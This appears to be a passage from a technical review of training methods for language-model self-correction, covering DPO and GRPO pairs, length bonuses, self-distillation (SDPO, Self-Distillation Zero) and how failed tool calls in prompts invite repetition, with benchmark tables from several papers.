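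Preference training can reduce usefulness even when the data include examples against needless refusal. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that often invented tools. They trained it with DPO on two kinds of pair. When the necessary tool was missing, the chosen response said so and the rejected one made up a tool. When the tool was available, the chosen response used it and the rejected one refused.

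| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tools, no tool available | 90.2% | 55.8% |
| Invented or misused tools, only an irrelevant tool available | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Reward on ordinary tool tasks | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues attribute the lower reward to greater caution. But the scores don't show whether the agent refused more tasks or did worse on the ones it attempted, for example because of likelihood displacement. The scores also don't separate hard tasks from easy ones.

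### Rewards for brevity

A bonus for short answers can discourage correction too, because finding and fixing a mistake takes extra text. Lee and colleagues tested a bonus of up to 0.2 for right answers. The shortest right answer in a group got the full bonus, and one twice as long got half.

On easy problems, this can turn a successful correction into a negative example. Suppose a group consists of two right answers, one written directly and the other twice as long because the model made a mistake and then fixed it. The direct answer gets a reward of 1.2 and the corrected one gets 1.1, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1. On hard problems, most groups also contain wrong answers, so a corrected answer usually still gets a positive advantage. But a model that learns not to correct itself on easy problems could carry that habit over to hard ones.

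With the bonus, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 58.5%, compared with 61.8% for GRPO without it and 60.5% before training. Lee and colleagues attribute this to weaker self-correction, which they measured by how often the model reached the right answer after first committing to a wrong one. On AIME 2025, however, the bonus made little difference (45.9% against 45.4%), and the averages over all four benchmarks were almost equal. The evidence that the bonus lowers accuracy on hard problems therefore comes mainly from AIME 2024, which is a small contest.

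Penalizing length can also help if the penalty applies only to unproductive reasoning. In the GRPO version of DASH, the penalty for a stretch of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer grows as the stretch continues. Removing that growth lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 55.3%. Removing the partial credit for responses that found the right answer but then abandoned it lowered accuracy further, to 54.6%.

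### Can a model that knows its chances still attempt hard fixes?

Keeping a draft is different from declining to answer. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, a wrong answer scored below "I don't know". With right-or-wrong scoring, a failed repair of a wrong draft scores the same as keeping the draft, unless the pipeline adds a penalty, as Structured Reasoning does with its 25% threshold. Keeping a bad draft can also be worse for the user than declining, because the user gets an error without a warning.

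The difficulty of a repair also doesn't always match its size. Replacing a faulty sorting routine with a standard library function may change half a program and almost always work, while a one-line fix for a timing bug may have little chance of working. Penalties for failure mainly discourage attempts that are unlikely to succeed. A model that can estimate its chance of success should still make the large change, and the selective caution that Wei and colleagues observed suggests that models can make such estimates to some extent.

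But knowing the chances isn't enough if training ignores what is at stake. A change that gains $g$ points with probability $p$ and otherwise loses $l$ is worth attempting when

$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}.$$

The threshold chance of success is 50% for the small edit and 17% for the ambitious fix. Preference pairs that include a copy of the draft set it at 50% for both. A model that correctly estimated a 20% chance of success for its ambitious fix would therefore learn not to attempt it, and better judgement would only make it keep the draft more consistently.

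Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish between errors of different sizes. They recommend stating the penalty in the prompt so that one model can adapt to different thresholds. A prompt for a revision could state both the possible gain and the possible loss. The same model could then learn to try a risky rewrite when the old version is easy to restore and to leave the code alone when it isn't.

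## Can a failed correction teach more when it is used differently?

Most of the methods so far use a failed revision only as an example to avoid. A pipeline can also put the failed revision in the prompt and train the model on what should come next, or compare it with a successful revision of the same draft.

### Rejecting the failure to correct

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) presents Self-Fix Step-DPO, which trains a model to correct itself partway through a mathematics solution. It builds on an earlier method, Step-DPO, whose pairs share a correct partial solution and prefer a right next step to a wrong one. Self-Fix Step-DPO starts with about 10,000 of these pairs. Its second stage moves the wrong step into the prompt. The chosen response now flags the error and gives the right step, while the rejected response carries on from the error.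 The loss is the usual one for DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(c \mid x, s_{<k}, s_k^-) - \beta\,\Delta(s_{k+1}^- \mid x, s_{<k}, s_k^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_{<k}$ the correct steps so far, $s_k^-$ the wrong step, $c$ the correction, and $s_{k+1}^-$ the step that continues from the wrong one.

Here the loss discourages keeping the draft unchanged, whereas the same loss on a copy pair built from a failed revision discourages changing it. In the earlier three-action example, a step of size 1 that favours the ambitious fix over keeping the draft lowers the probability of keeping it from 0.60 to 0.28. The probability of an ambitious fix rises from 0.10 to 0.34, and that of a small fix rises from 0.30 to 0.38, although the small fix isn't in the pair.

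The researchers built 8,416 correction pairs from the Step-DPO data. Each correction opens with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "There is a mistake." The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks and the paper's "self-correction rate".

| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Step-DPO | Self-Fix Step-DPO | Self-correction rate, untrained | Self-Fix Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT | 49.0% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 8.1% | 14.2% |
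| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 50.9% | 51.1% | 53.4% | 8.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 50.2% | 51.9% | 53.0% | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 65.0% | 69.8% | 70.2% | 21.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9% | 63.9% | 64.5% | 35.8% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.0% | 51.9% | 52.0% | 37.0% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 68.9% | 68.8% | 69.4% | 37.5% | 43.8% |

The average gain over Step-DPO is about 1 point, or 1.3 points in a variant where GPT-4o adds an explanation of each error. Some of this gain could come from longer training, since Step-DPO is only the first stage of the method's training. The largest gain is on Qwen2-7B-SFT, and most of it comes from one set of 272 undergraduate science problems.

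The self-correction rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines it as the share of self-correcting solutions that end up right, but mostly discusses it as how often models self-correct. If it is a frequency, part of the rise in five models results from the method, because the researchers detect corrections by searching for the stock phrases they trained the models to write. The rate fell in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which already had high rates before training.

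With Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also compared their method with LEMMA and S²R, two other methods that train models to correct themselves. The Self-Fix model flagged 33.2% of its wrong steps, compared with 49.9% for LEMMA and 54.6% for S²R, yet it scored higher on MATH (51.0%, compared with 48.5% and 48.7%). The researchers conclude that it corrects more selectively. That is plausible, but the share of wrong steps flagged doesn't measure how often a model flags correct ones. The correction pairs also don't train the model to avoid these false alarms, because every prompt contains an error.

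Correction pairs also did little good on their own. When the researchers skipped the first stage, Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 53.1% on MATH, down from 53.9% before this training, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score also dropped below its starting point. The models apparently had to get better at writing correct steps before they could benefit from practice at replacing wrong ones.

The errors in these prompts came from first attempts. A developer could use a failed revision in the same way by putting it in the prompt and preferring a response that identifies what the revision made worse. *ARIES* does something similar by training the model to turn a failed revision back into the original draft.

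### Practising on old mistakes

*ScRPO* keeps a pool of the model's wrong answers and returns to it every five training iterations. The pool is limited to problems that the model solves in 33% to 66% of its attempts. The model receives a prompt with the problem, its wrong answer and a statement that it failed, and has to analyze the error and then write a corrected solution.

The reward depends on whether the corrected solution is right, but training applies it only to the tokens of the analysis. When a correction fails, training penalizes the diagnosis but not the rewritten solution. The aim is to teach ways of finding errors that also work on other problems. But a correct diagnosis followed by a careless calculation gets the same penalty as a wrong diagnosis, and most of the harmful chart revisions described earlier followed a correct diagnosis.

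On first answers, the smaller of the two trained models averaged 64.8% across five benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for GRPO, and the larger averaged 77.8%, compared with 76.4%. Both models also more than doubled their success rate at correcting old errors, which started at 8.4% for the smaller model and 15.2% for the larger one.

Most attempts at correction still failed. If the model writes eight corrections of each answer and each correction has an 8.4% chance of success, about half of these groups of eight contain no success and so have no effect on training.

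### A model as its own teacher

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gets more detailed guidance from a wrong answer. In the first phase, the model answers a problem, is told in a sentence whether the answer was right, and then revises it. The pipeline discards wrong revisions and trains the model on about 6,000 successful ones, both as revisions of a given answer and as single responses that contain the mistake and its correction.

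The second phase uses distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first phase. It sees the student's answer and whether that answer was right, while the student sees only the problem. At every token of the answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

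where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point and $f$ is the extra information that the teacher sees. Unlike GRPO's uniform penalty, the training signal for a wrong answer falls mostly on a few tokens near the mistake, and it also indicates which tokens would have been better.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 41.1% |
| Imitation of right answers only | 54.3% | 46.7% |
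| GRPO | 53.1% | 44.8% |
| Self-Distillation Zero, first phase | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| Self-Distillation Zero, both phases | 60.3% | 51.5% |

These are averages over eight mathematics and coding benchmarks. The second row gives the results for a pipeline that discards failures. Keeping them as context for successful revisions raised accuracy by a further three to four points. The first phase also made the models' answers much longer, but the second phase cut their length by about half.

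He and colleagues also measured revision directly, by telling Qwen3-4B whether its answer to a 2024 AIME problem was right and asking for another. Revising raised accuracy by 1.1 points before training, 5.0 after the first phase and 5.3 after the second. Assuming revision never made a right answer wrong, the model corrected roughly 3% of its wrong answers before training and about 15% afterwards. When the researchers skipped the first phase, distillation barely improved accuracy and did not improve revising, apparently because the teacher had not learned to revise.

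*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses a similar loss without separately training the model to revise. In its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt also includes feedback such as an error message, a right answer from the same group, or both. Suppose the student writes code to list the numbers up to $n$, and the feedback is that $n$ should not be included. The teacher then gives less probability to the part of the code that includes $n$ and changes little else. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.8, the advantage is −1.39, while tokens on which they agree have an advantage of zero.

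With Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. But SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. All these scores are for first attempts.

### Can self-distillation remove useful doubt?

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that SDPO can make a model worse at mathematics. When they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a teacher model given full solutions, accuracy on problems from two competitions fell by about 40% (AIME 2024) and 15% (AMC 2023). GRPO raised both scores slightly.

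A teacher model has little need to express doubt when its prompt includes the solution. The model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 9 times per response when given a solution, compared with about 183 times without one. A student model that copies this confident style loses habits that would help it notice an error when no solution is available.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Kim, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers that it had written while seeing the solution, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. After the same training on 800 correct answers written without seeing the solution, it scored 51.0%. In the second, they penalized words of doubt during GRPO, and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO.

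*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models corrected themselves less often after fine-tuning on right answers without expressions of doubt. The fine-tuning also lowered one model's AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 6.7% and another's from 16.7% to 3.3%, drops of two and four problems on a 30-problem contest.

The harm can stay hidden when the training and test problems are very similar. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, holding back some of the unit tests. When Kim, Luo and colleagues trained on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, SDPO learned those problems quickly but did worse on new ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) likewise reports that GRPO generalizes better than SDPO.

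In Self-Distillation Zero, words that announce a revision also became rarer during the second phase, yet accuracy rose and the gain from revising held steady. Its teacher saw an answer and a verdict instead of a separate solution, which may have left more room for doubt. Self-Distillation Zero also trained models that don't normally reason at length. When it applied a related method to Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the model's performance on competition problems fell.

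### A failure in the prompt can invite repetition

A model that reads a failed attempt may copy it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in small agents, which act by writing calls to software tools. When a call fails, most agent software adds the call and its error message to the prompt and asks the model to continue. Gumaan defines the corrective gain of this record as

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o),$$

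where $a$ is the failed call, $o$ the error message and $C$ the prompt before the attempt. A positive gain means that the record makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

The gain was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It averaged about −1.03 per token, so the record multiplied the odds of each token of the failed call by about 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always generated their most likely next token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Nearly all of these repeats came from the SmolLM2 family, and two of the six models produced none.

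To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The failed call's presence in the prompt accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying text, regardless of the message that followed. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no measurable difference.

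Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks:

| Treatment of failed calls | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted in full | 31% | 42% |
| Quoted, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Described instead of quoted | 16% | 33% |
| Quoted, but the model can't generate the same text | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted from the prompt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failure did worst because the model always chose its most likely next token, so the same prompt produced the same call. Random sampling would weaken this effect. The two individual methods that best prevented repeats did not help the model solve more tasks.

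The study didn't train any models, and within each model family the larger one copied less. But Hübotter and colleagues found a related effect in Qwen3-8B when they varied what the SDPO teacher could see:

| Information in the teacher's prompt | Teacher got the same test output as the failed attempt | Accuracy of the trained student |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| A right answer | 12.1% | 42.6% |
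| Both | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 30.0% | 44.5% |

When the teacher was shown the failed attempt, it reproduced that attempt's result three times as often, and the student learned and explored less. *ScRPO* may have the same problem. Its models could solve the problems in the pool from scratch at least a third of the time, but initially corrected only 8% to 15% of their errors on those problems. The prompt's rigid format could also explain part of that gap.

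A failed attempt may do less harm when it is paired with a successful one. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) gives the teacher both, with an instruction to avoid the mistake. In one case study, the trained model solved a problem on which SDPO's accuracy was 17.5%.

In revision training, a model needs the draft in order to edit it, so describing the failure instead of quoting it is only a partial remedy. But after a revision fails, a pipeline could show the model the original draft with a short description of what the revision broke.

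### Comparing revisions of the same draft

To see why sibling pairs don't reward copying, split the log-probability of a changed version $y$ of a draft $d$ into two parts:

$$\log\pi(y \mid x, d) = \log P(\text{change} \mid x, d) + \log\pi(y \mid \text{change}, x, d)$$

The probability of a revision is the probability that the model changes the draft at all, multiplied by the probability that it then chooses this particular change. In a sibling pair, both responses change the draft, so the first factor is the same for both and cancels out of the DPO loss. It doesn't cancel in a copy pair, where the unchanged draft is preferred to a failed revision, so training can lower the loss by making every change less likely. Sibling pairs can still affect copying indirectly. If both revisions lose probability through likelihood displacement, some of it may go to an unchanged copy.

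Some of the sampled revisions may be copies of the draft. These are useful with right-or-wrong scoring, because a successful change beats a copy of a wrong draft, and a copy of a right draft beats a change that breaks it. The pairs then favour changing wrong drafts and keeping right ones. With graded scores, however, a copy of the draft that passes 6 tests also beats a rewrite that passes 4, which turns the sibling pair into a copy pair. A developer who uses graded scores would therefore have to remove copies of faulty drafts before building the pairs.

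CIPO and the shared-draft scheme for charts compare siblings through group advantages instead of pairs. With right-or-wrong scoring, either approach needs at least one success for each draft. Hard problems seldom supply one:

| Chance that a revision succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 8 revisions | Revisions needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 9 |
| 10% | 57% | 29 |
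| 1% | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2,995 |

Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash repaired 9.5% of its wrong drafts, which is close to the rate in the second row. For the problems in the last row, a developer would have to sample thousands of revisions per draft or get a successful revision from another source, such as a stronger model.

Detailed feedback can partly make up for the lack of a successful attempt. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They updated the model on the feedback after each failure, and it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling took.

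But error messages alone may not be enough. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that SDPO got much worse when it sampled only one attempt per problem, so the teacher never saw another attempt that had succeeded. In the paper's method, the model writes an explanation of each failure and adds reusable lessons to a "playbook". The method removes lessons that mislead the model at least as often as they help. The teacher sees both the explanation and the playbook along with the failed attempt.

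At first, the model could almost never write correct short programs in an unfamiliar language. A variant of SDPO reached 0.57% accuracy on this task, and the new method reached 35.8%. On another task, the explanations and playbook mainly reduced the number of problems on which every attempt failed. SDPO with eight attempts per problem mainly increased the number on which every attempt succeeded.

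These were also first attempts, and the method learned from successes as well as failures, because it stored any successful answer and showed it to the teacher if the problem came up again. The feedback was also unusually good. Zhang and colleagues wrote detailed messages for each way a program could fail, so that the model could infer the cause. A test that reports only "wrong answer" would give the model much less information about why the program failed.
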